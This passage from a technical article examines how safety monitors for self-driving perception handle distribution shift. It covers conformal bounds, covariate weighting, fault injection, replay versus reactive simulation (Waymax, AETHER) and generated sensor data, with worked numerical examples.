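The same problem arises with missed people. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* compares a filter that rejects images whose features lie far from the training data with a monitor trained on the detector's misses. On ordinary photographs, the detector found 65.1% of the people in the images the filter accepted, barely more than in all images, and 84.5% in those the trained monitor accepted. After a large shift, to images such as cartoons, sketches and bad weather, the trained monitor's lead over the filter shrank from 19 percentage points to 1.4.

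A monitor that reads only the inputs can't detect a pure concept shift, such as when pedestrians at a kerb usually wait in one city but usually step out in another. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, varied the harm and novelty of shifts separately. It made harmful shifts by rotating the boundary between two classes, and harmless ones by moving the inputs along that boundary. The study's own monitor raised no alarms on small harmless shifts but did on larger ones. According to the paper, some false alarms of this kind are unavoidable for a monitor without labels.

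With a few labels, a company can measure the harm directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm only when the average error since deployment clearly exceeds the original error by more than a set tolerance. To reduce hand labelling, the monitor uses a second model to label most of the data and a small hand-labelled sample to correct the result. For example, suppose the detector's error rate on 10,000 frames is 12% according to the second model's labels. On 200 other frames, it is 11% according to the second model's labels and 14% according to human labels. The corrected estimate is 12% plus the 3-point difference, or 15%.

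Zhang and colleagues tested this on image classification, language models and telecommunications, but not on driving. Averaging over the whole period since deployment could also delay the alarm. If a detector's error rate were 5% for 90 days and then rose to 15%, the average would take another 23 days to rise by more than 2 percentage points. A company could avoid this by restarting the average whenever it enters a new city.

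### How a conformal bound fails

A conformal bound is valid only if new cases are exchangeable with those in the calibration set. Suppose a monitor estimates the gap to the car ahead, and engineers calibrate it on 100 cases, 90 on dry roads and 10 on wet ones.

| Error in the estimated gap | Dry cases | Wet cases |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 m | 87 | 4 |
| Between 1 and 2 m | 3 | 3 |
| 2.2, 2.5 and 2.9 m | 0 | 3 |

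For a 90% guarantee, the engineers use the 91st smallest error, 1 metre, as the bound. It holds in 97% of dry cases but only 40% of wet ones, which meets the guarantee while one case in ten is wet. If the car moves to a city where half the cases are wet, coverage falls to about 68%, although the monitor is no worse on either kind of road. Another test on the old log would still show 91% coverage.

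### Weighting the calibration cases

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced a repair that gives each calibration case a weight, *w*(*x*), equal to how likely its conditions are in the new setting divided by how likely they were in the old one. The bound *C* is the smallest value for which the cases with errors up to *C* carry enough of the total weight:

Σ *w*(*x*ᵢ) over cases with *e*ᵢ ≤ *C*  ≥  (1 − *a*) × (Σ *w*(*x*ᵢ) over all cases + *w*(*x*ₙₑw))

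Here *a* is the permitted failure rate and *x*ₙₑw is the new case, whose error isn't known yet. In the example, wet cases rise from 10% to 50%, so each gets a weight of 5. Dry cases fall from 90% to 50%, so each gets 0.56. The 100 cases then have a total weight of 100. Cases with errors up to 2 metres have a combined weight of 85, and each of the last three wet cases adds 5. A new wet case brings the total to 105, so the bound has to cover cases with a combined weight of at least 94.5. The combined weight reaches 95 at an error of 2.5 metres, which becomes the new bound.

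The repaired bound depends heavily on a few wet cases. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that weighting reduces the effective sample size and makes the statistical coverage more variable. A common estimate of that size is (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², which gives 36 for these 100 cases. Larger weights weaken the guarantee more. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), one group has a weight of 21, and guarantees that scale with the largest weight are only as strong as they would be with a calibration set 21 times smaller. The 1,066 Waymo scenarios that Hoxha and colleagues used for calibration would then count as about 51.

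Engineers rarely know the weights in advance, but they can estimate them with a classifier like the one Lu and colleagues used. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of old and new cases and gives a case a probability *h* of being new, that case's weight is *h*/(1 − *h*). For example, a probability of 0.8 gives a weight of 4. Training the classifier requires recordings from the new conditions, but nobody has to label them.

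Two assumptions limit the method. *KMM-CP* (2026) explains that any condition that occurs in the new setting must also be possible in the calibration data. If the log has no snow, weighting has no snowy cases to emphasise. The errors must also stay the same for a given input, so weighting can't correct for pedestrians who behave differently at the same kerb.

### Enlarging the bound for a stated shift

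Another repair leaves the calibration cases alone and makes the bound larger. Engineers first state how much conditions might change, using two numbers. Each error may grow by up to *η* metres, and a further share *ρ* of cases may change in any way at all. Apart from a small correction for sample size, the bound is:

*C* = (error at the 1 − *a* + *ρ* quantile) + *η*

With *a* = 0.1, *ρ* = 0.05 and *η* = 5 metres, engineers take the 95th percentile of the old errors instead of the 90th, then add 5 metres. If *ρ* is as large as *a*, no finite bound is possible.

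Long and colleagues tested this on nuScenes with the constant-speed predictor. They calibrated on 1,000 vehicles and other road users going straight, then tested on ones that were turning. The bound is the radius of a circle around the predicted position six seconds ahead. They repeated the test 1,000 times with different calibration cases.

| Correction | Statistical coverage | Radius | Repeats with at least 90% |
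|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 20.3 m | 0% |
| *η* = 5 m, *ρ* = 0.05, guarantee on average | 90.5% | 30.2 m | 65.7% |
| *η* = 8 m | 91.8% | 31.1 m | 96.6% |
| *η* = 5 m, *ρ* = 0.05, guarantee for most calibration sets | 96.9% | 36.7 m | 100% |

The corrections restored the guarantee, but a circle with a radius of 30 metres can cover a whole junction, and a planner that had to avoid it would often have no path left. Most of that size comes from the predictor rather than the method. The predictor's 90th-percentile error on turning road users was 29.7 metres, so any valid bound of this form has to be about that large. A predictor that used the map would probably need a much smaller circle.

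The allowances also happened to suit this shift. The 90th-percentile error rose by 9.5 metres between straight and turning traffic, and the 8-metre allowance and the correction for sample size together covered the increase. A team that had guessed 2 metres would have set a radius of about 25 metres, and the old data would not have shown that this was too small. In a separate test on photographs, Long and colleagues kept the allowance fixed while they increased blur, fog or noise in five steps. Their stricter correction kept its guarantee for all three only at the two mildest levels.

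In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) try to keep the allowance for a shift small. Their system observes a condition such as traffic density and uses a generative model to produce calibration data for it. It then enlarges the bound only enough to cover the difference between the generated data and reality. They tested the system in a simulator. To use it on the road, a company would still need varied recordings to train the generator and a limit on the generator's error.

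### Calibrating on similar cases

A bound can also adapt to each scene by giving more weight to similar calibration cases. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) applies this to models that interpret both images and text. The model receives a front-camera image with the car's planned path drawn on it and judges whether following the path would cause a collision within 2.5 seconds. The monitor finds similar scenes in the calibration data, sets a threshold from them and corrects it using separate held-out cases. Like the method of Luo and colleagues, it calibrates separately on unsafe cases to limit missed alarms.

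The team tested the monitor only in the CARLA simulator, on 15,321 frames from scenarios not used for calibration. The target was to catch 90% of the unsafe frames.

| Monitor | Unsafe frames caught, Qwen | False alarm rate, Qwen | Unsafe frames caught, Cosmos | False alarm rate, Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 4.6% | 0.3% | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Same threshold for every scene | 77.5% | 27.7% | 80.5% | 30.4% |
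| Threshold from similar scenes | 89.6% | 51.8% | 88.4% | 44.5% |

Local calibration brought both models close to the target, but with Qwen the monitor raised an alarm on 51.8% of the safe frames, and only about one alarm in four was correct. Part of the improvement comes from raising more alarms. If the Qwen version with a single threshold had added alarms at random until it reached the same false alarm rate, it would have caught about 85% of the unsafe frames. The remaining 5 points or so could reflect better calibration, or a lower single threshold might have achieved the same gain.

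Marques and colleagues acknowledge that exchangeability doesn't hold in their test, because neighbouring frames are correlated and the test scenarios differ from the calibration ones. All 40,455 frames come from 30 underlying scenarios of three types: hard braking, pedestrians on the road and a wall. The result is therefore encouraging evidence about unseen versions of those three situations, but it isn't evidence about other kinds of situation. Giving more weight to the nearest calibration cases doesn't make them relevant if none of them resembles the new scene.

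### Updating the bound while driving

Adaptive conformal prediction enlarges the bound each time the bound fails and shrinks it slightly after each success. The method needs no estimate of the shift beforehand. Rahaman and colleagues point out that the guarantee applies only to the average over time, so the bound could still fail throughout an hour of snow.

The method also needs feedback soon afterwards on whether the bound held. The software can check a predicted path against the actual one within seconds, but a missed pedestrian may never be recorded. If the software treated the lack of a recorded miss as a success, it would keep shrinking the bound while the detector kept missing people.

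*WATCH* (2025) adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm for harmful shifts. It also distinguishes changes in the right answers from inputs so far outside the old data that it can't easily adapt. This would help engineers decide what to collect next, since the first case requires new labels and the second requires new recordings.

### What the old log can't supply

Each repair needs something that a recording of the old conditions doesn't contain.

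| Repair | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Weighting | Recordings from the new conditions, and similar cases in the old log |
| Enlarging the bound | A limit on the size of the shift |
| Calibrating on similar cases | Cases in the calibration set that resemble the new ones |
| Updating while driving | The true outcome, soon after each prediction |

Long and colleagues say that every method they compare for shifted data relies on assumptions, and they list estimating the size of the shift from data as an open problem. A team that already has labelled cases from the new city may not need to correct for the shift. It can recalibrate using only those cases, and nine are enough for a 90% bound.

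Before entering a new city, a company could find the bound that each city it already knows needs, and use the largest. If the new city were like a random draw from the same group, the chance that it needed a larger bound than all *n* earlier ones would be 1/(*n* + 1). The Motion Dataset covers six cities, so the chance would be one in seven, which is too high for a 90% guarantee. With Waymo's 14 service areas, it would be one in 15. But companies don't choose cities at random, and if a company started in places with little snow, its first snowy city could need a larger bound than any of the others.

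## Injected faults, simulation and what happens after an alarm

Correcting a monitor's threshold for a new city improves safety only if the car responds well to the alarm, and the result also depends on how other road users react. A driving log contains neither response, so researchers use substitutes, which range from deleting one detection in a log to generating whole scenes.

### After the brakes go on

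Suppose a recorded car is driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h). Another car follows 12 metres behind at the same speed, and a pedestrian stands at the kerb 35 metres ahead. At second 3, the monitor raises an alarm and a simulated version of the car brakes at 6 m/s². Everything else comes from the recording.

| Time | Distance covered by the recorded car | Distance covered by the braking car | Gap to the replayed car behind | Distance to the pedestrian in the recorded image | Distance from the braking car to the pedestrian |
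|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 0 m | 0 m | 12 m | 35 m | 35 m |
| 4 s | 15 m | 12 m | 9 m | 20 m | 23 m |
| 5 s | 30 m | 18 m | 0 m | 5 m | 17 m |

At second 5, the replayed car drives into the back of the braking car because it cannot slow down. The camera images are also wrong because they come from a car that never braked. They show the pedestrian 5 metres away instead of 17, so a monitor that uses them would keep raising alarms as if the brakes had failed.

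On a real road, the outcome would depend on how quickly the driver behind reacted. If both cars brake equally hard, the car behind avoids a crash only if its driver reacts within 0.8 seconds, the time it takes to cover the 12-metre gap. Researchers can check the alarm at second 3 against the labels, but the log doesn't contain that reaction time because the recorded driver had nothing to react to.

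Collisions of this kind can account for most of the collisions in a test. *AETHER* (2026) describes a test system that reconstructs recorded scenes and lets planning software drive in them. With replayed traffic, 39% to 47% of runs ended in a collision, depending on the planner. In most of them, a recorded vehicle ran into a car that had left its recorded path, and 98% of those were rear-end collisions. Only 6% followed braking harder than 4 m/s², so driving a little more slowly than the recorded car can be enough to cause one. A monitor that brakes hard would probably cause more of them.

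Replay also can't show how much time a car would lose to unnecessary stops. *WorkIng* (2026), a dataset of motorway work zones, notes that the log fixes how far the car gets, so researchers can't measure the trade-off between progress and safety. The car would cover the same distance in such a test even if the monitor signalled a stop at every traffic cone.

### Leaving real traffic behind

Some researchers avoid driving logs because dangerous events are scarce in them. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, wanted to predict from camera images whether a vehicle would soon become unsafe. They used a simulated racing car, a simulated pole balanced on a cart and a small physical racing car rather than datasets such as Waymo's because they needed many safety violations. The simulators also supplied unlimited data with the vehicle's exact position.

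The racing car provided 240,000 training samples and three more sets of 60,000. Even so, the most accurate predictor labelled 18% of the unsafe cases as safe when predicting 60 frames ahead, and 36% when predicting 180 frames ahead. A case counted as unsafe if the car left the track, which was otherwise empty. Such data can show how a method becomes less accurate as it predicts further ahead, but they include no pedestrians or traffic, and no detector that could miss them.

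### Deleting a detection from a log

Fault injection adds artificial errors to a detector's output on real driving recordings. A researcher takes a frame in which the detector found every pedestrian, deletes one pedestrian from the output and checks whether the monitor raises an alarm. The researcher can also move a box by 3 metres or change its class to test the monitor on other kinds of error. The researcher knows exactly what each injected error is and can create hundreds of them from a single segment.

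Deleting a pedestrian's box from the detector's output can test monitors that compare that output with another source, such as a geometric check that can still find the pedestrian's lidar points. It doesn't work for a monitor such as TRIM, which reads the detector's activations. Those still come from a detector that found the pedestrian, so TRIM would be right not to raise an alarm. To test TRIM, a researcher would have to damage the sensor data until the detector missed someone.

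Injected errors also differ from natural ones in where they occur. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the detector's misses when the object is in plain view and 40% when it is partly hidden. If a researcher deletes objects at random and 80% of them are in plain view, the monitor catches 84% of the injected misses. If 80% of the detector's real misses are partly hidden objects, the same monitor catches only 51% of those. Researchers can reduce this gap by measuring which objects the detector tends to miss and deleting similar ones, but they need some real misses to do this.

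### Planning again without the missing car

Deleting a detection is more informative if the planner then has to plan without it. *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used this method to build SPARQ, a neural network that judges whether a missed object makes the car's plan dangerous. SPARQ assumes that another monitor has already found the missed object and estimated its position and speed.

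They created each example from a recorded scene in the Las Vegas part of nuPlan:

1. Choose a random position for the error.
2. If a road user is nearby, delete it from the planner's object list. If there is none, leave the list alone and add an invented road user to the true scene.
3. Run the planner on the incomplete list.
4. Score the resulting plan against the complete scene, using a ranked set of driving rules with collision avoidance at the top.

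The team favoured deletions over additions because a deleted car had been in the original scene, so none of its past movement had to be invented. They introduced about 25 errors for each of 60,000 scenes, producing 1.5 million edited scenes. They sorted the plans by score into safe, risky and safety-critical.

The comparison methods in the table assume much worse behaviour from the missed vehicle. Two of them reject any plan that crosses the area the vehicle could reach, and the third assumes that both vehicles steer towards a collision.

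| Method | Critical plans caught | Share of plans called critical that were critical |
|---|---|---|
| SPARQ | 92% | 72% |
| Reachable area, vehicle may change speed | 99% | 30% |
| Reachable area, constant speed | 92% | 35% |
| Both vehicles steer towards a collision | 94% | 23% |

SPARQ raises far fewer false alarms than the most cautious method, but it misses 8% of critical plans, while that method misses 1%. SPARQ's 72% share of correct warnings also depends on how often the researchers' edits created a dangerous situation. If the 8.1% false alarm rate they report applies to the critical class, about 19% of the test plans were critical. If only 5% of missed objects on the road made a plan critical, the share of correct warnings would fall to about 37%.

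SPARQ can score 256 candidate plans in 0.024 seconds, so it can also suggest an alternative. In one example, the car changes lanes to avoid an undetected vehicle ahead. In another, it has a kerb on one side and a vehicle on the other, and SPARQ picks a path that leaves the road to get past. Chakraborty and colleagues give no success rate for these recoveries across the whole test set. The answers treated as correct also come from predictions in which other vehicles keep to their lanes and pedestrians hold their speed, so nobody in the scene responds when the car swerves.

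### Traffic that reacts

A simulator can start from a log and then let the other vehicles respond to the self-driving car. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) describes one that Waymo built around its Motion Dataset. The simulator sets up each scene from the first second of a nine-second window. Software then controls the self-driving car and can also control the other vehicles. That leaves about eight seconds to simulate an alarm and its consequences.

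The reacting cars in Waymax stay on their recorded paths but adjust their speed based on the distance to whatever is in front and its relative speed. Fu and colleagues trained one planner among replayed cars and another among reacting cars, then tested each planner in both kinds of traffic.

| Planner trained among | Runs with a collision, replayed traffic | Runs with a collision, reacting traffic |
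|---|---|---|
| Replayed cars | 8.67% | 4.91% |
| Reacting cars | 25.15% | 6.50% |

Both planners crashed less when other cars reacted to them, partly because the cars behind them braked. But the planner trained with reacting cars did worse than the other in both tests. Fu and colleagues think it learned to exploit the other cars, which stopped to avoid collisions and so gave it less reason to learn to avoid them itself.

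A test of a monitor's braking could go wrong in the same way. In the earlier example, a replayed car always hits the braking car. A car that follows the Waymax rule would probably stop in time, because the rule as described includes no reaction time. Real drivers fall between these extremes, and how often needless braking causes rear-end collisions depends on where they fall. Like Zoox, Cruise has had such crashes. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese column on simulation and robotaxis, mentions that Cruise recalled nearly 1,200 vehicles for inappropriate hard braking, which in some cases led to collisions and injuries.

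*AETHER* measures the replay problem more directly, by running the same 656 episodes with replayed traffic and with reacting traffic. Reacting traffic cut the collisions that were not the planner's fault from 195 to 9. Collisions that were the planner's fault rose from 113 to 139, which could be chance. The four planners ranked the same with both kinds of traffic. Replay may therefore be good enough for comparing planners even when its collision rates are badly wrong, but *AETHER* states that nobody has tested whether its reacting traffic matches real driving.

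*nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces nuPlan's rule-based cars with learned ones and checks how often they leave the road or hit each other. Those checks can expose absurd traffic, but a simulated car can pass them and still brake too early or too late when the car ahead stops suddenly. A more relevant check would be to find cars in the logs that braked hard, start the simulation a second before they braked, and compare how the simulated and real drivers behind them respond.

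There is also an argument for keeping replay. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains its driving model in reacting traffic but tests it in replay, on the grounds that a score in reacting traffic depends on the accuracy of the traffic model as well as the car's performance. Replay is also inaccurate, but in the same way for every planner, so it is a reasonable way to compare versions of a planner. It can't help to estimate how many injuries a monitor would prevent.

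In Waymax, about 0.6% of runs include a collision even when the self-driving car follows its own recorded path among reacting cars. Fu and colleagues attribute this to noise in the bounding boxes and the logged data, and treat it as the lowest rate a planner can be expected to reach. Waymax also doesn't simulate sensors, so it could not run a lidar check or a monitor of the detector's activations. It could run the rule-checking monitors of Hoxha and colleagues, which need only a picture drawn from the positions of road users.

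### Running the complete driving system

Monitors that need sensor data can run in a simulator that renders the whole street. Antonante and colleagues used the LGSVL simulator with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. They built ten difficult scenarios, including an overturned truck, two turkeys and a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked truck. They let Apollo's detectors fail on their own instead of injecting errors into the object list.

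The monitor compares the object lists from the camera, the lidar, the radar and the software that combines them. For each of the six pairs, it tests whether the lists have the same number of objects in the area both cover, whether matching objects lie within 2.5 metres of each other, and whether their classes agree. A diagnostic graph links each of these 18 tests to the failures that could explain a disagreement. If the lidar and radar agree but the camera disagrees with the radar, the camera is most likely at fault.

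The best algorithm for reading the graph at a single moment judged 93.3% of the possible failures correctly, against 84.9% for a simple rule that blames everything connected to a failed test. Most possible failures are absent at any given moment, though, which makes a high accuracy easy to reach. The algorithm's recall was only 67%. On the simpler question of whether anything at all had failed, it was right 76.7% of the time and the simple rule 89.1%. An engineer who only needs an alarm may therefore be better off with the simple rule. The graph is more useful for choosing a response, such as ignoring the camera for a while. (The test set had only 165 samples, from the same ten scenarios as the training data.)

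In an extra scenario, a deer crosses the road. The monitor first raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision, when the radar detected the deer and the camera didn't. At 8.43 m/s, the car needed about 1.4 seconds to stop. Over ten runs in varied light and weather, the average warning time was 7.54 seconds, with no false alarms.

But the researchers only calculated the stop and did not have the car perform it. That matters because the alarm stopped for a few metres, when the deer was outside the radar's field of view and the camera and lidar both missed it, so the lists agreed. A car that braked only while the alarm was on would have released its brakes with the deer still ahead.

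These failures are more natural than deletions, but they occur on computer-generated street scenes. Apollo's camera detector was trained on the Waymo Open Dataset, so these scenes were a distribution shift for it, and the graphics may have caused some of its misses. Antonante and colleagues leave tests on real recordings to future work.

*Perception Simplex* did connect the alarm to the brakes, also with Apollo in LGSVL. Each run began with a vehicle in the car's path. The tests covered eight starting speeds from 5 to 40 m/s, ten distances from 10 to 100 metres and three set-ups, with ten runs of each combination, for a total of 2,400 runs. In one set-up, Apollo drove alone. In another, the car braked from the first moment, which gave the best result that braking could achieve. In the third, the obstacle was deleted from Apollo's detections, and the lidar-based monitor was left to respond.

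At starting speeds below the calculated safe limit of 17.71 m/s, the monitor's results were identical to those of immediate braking. This is good evidence that the complete chain from lidar points to brakes works as the proof requires, which the test on Waymo recordings could not show. Matching immediate braking doesn't mean that every run ended safely. At 15 m/s, a car braking at 7.5 m/s² needs 15 metres to stop, so it can't avoid an obstacle that starts 10 metres away. Above the limit, the monitor had more collisions than immediate braking.

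Several features of the test favour the monitor. Every run had an obstacle ahead, so braking was always right, and the researchers note that false detections sometimes helped by making a fast car brake early. The scenario has no car behind, so braking couldn't cause a rear-end collision. The researchers also left out the roughly 0.3% of runs in which the car became unstable at 35 or 40 m/s and left the road. Those may be simulator faults, but a test of emergency braking should count runs in which the car leaves the road.

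The injected fault was also unusually simple. A real detector may find an obstacle, lose it and find it again within a second. The monitor releases the brakes each time the detector reports the obstacle, and these runs don't show how the car behaves when that happens repeatedly. Deleting a detection also leaves the lidar data intact, whereas fog could make the detector and the monitor fail together.

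### Generated camera and lidar data

The last substitute is meant to combine real streets with sensor data that change with the car's actions. One approach rebuilds a recorded scene in 3D and renders it from the car's new position. *CriticalScenes* (2026) starts from ordinary recordings and uses such rebuilt scenes to put other vehicles on a collision course with the car. This could supply the imminent risks that Bansal and colleagues found absent from 24 Waymo sequences.

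In simulation, rendering errors can look like driving errors. *RECAST* (2026) added a vehicle to reconstructed Waymo scenes, where it cut in, approached from the opposite direction or stood still facing the self-driving car. The outcomes changed with the method used to render the vehicle, even though the planner and the vehicle's movements stayed the same. A recording often shows only one side of a parked van, so software has to generate the other side when the simulated car drives past. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs might raise an alarm at the generated side, and a researcher could easily mistake that for a reaction to danger.

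*AETHER* marks which steps of a simulation to trust, based on how far the car's heading and position have moved from the recorded ones. It marked 78% of all steps as trusted. When the simulated traffic reacted to the car, 64% of the collisions that were the planner's fault happened in trusted steps, and *AETHER* attributes only those to the planner. Emergency manoeuvres take a car away from its recorded path, so this filter may exclude the most important steps when testing a monitor that responds by swerving. Tests of monitors that brake in a straight line should be less affected.

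The Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) announced in February, generates camera and lidar data instead of reconstructing them. It adapts Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that produces interactive 3D environments. Engineers can change the car's driving, the road layout, the traffic signals and the other road users, or describe the weather in words. They can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would record. Waymo says the model stays realistic when the simulated car leaves the recorded route, where reconstructions break down for lack of data.

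For a monitor, this would allow the missing experiment, which is to start from a real drive, let the alarm trigger the brakes and generate what the sensors would then record. But Waymo's announcement supports its claims of realism only with video clips and 3D views, not measurements. A useful measurement would be to run the same detector on a real drive and on a generated copy, then compare which pedestrians it misses in each. The lidar data need particular care because Genie 3 learned from video. It may be able to generate a realistic image of an elephant, but Waymo has probably recorded few lidar returns from one. If the generated returns are too clean, a geometric check will perform better in simulated rain or snow than in real rain or snow.

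Generating a hazard in simulation doesn't ensure that the car can handle it. Waymo's generated clips from February include a flooded street. In May, the company recalled about 3,800 robotaxis because some couldn't avoid flooded parts of the road, and in June it recalled 3,871 over closed work zones. DoNews cautions against blaming the world model for these failures, since familiar hazards can combine with speed, traffic and temporary signs in ways that no simulation included. It adds that a car may enter a closed work zone because it failed to recognise the closure or because it prioritised avoiding some other risk. An injected perception error would reproduce only the failure to recognise the closure.
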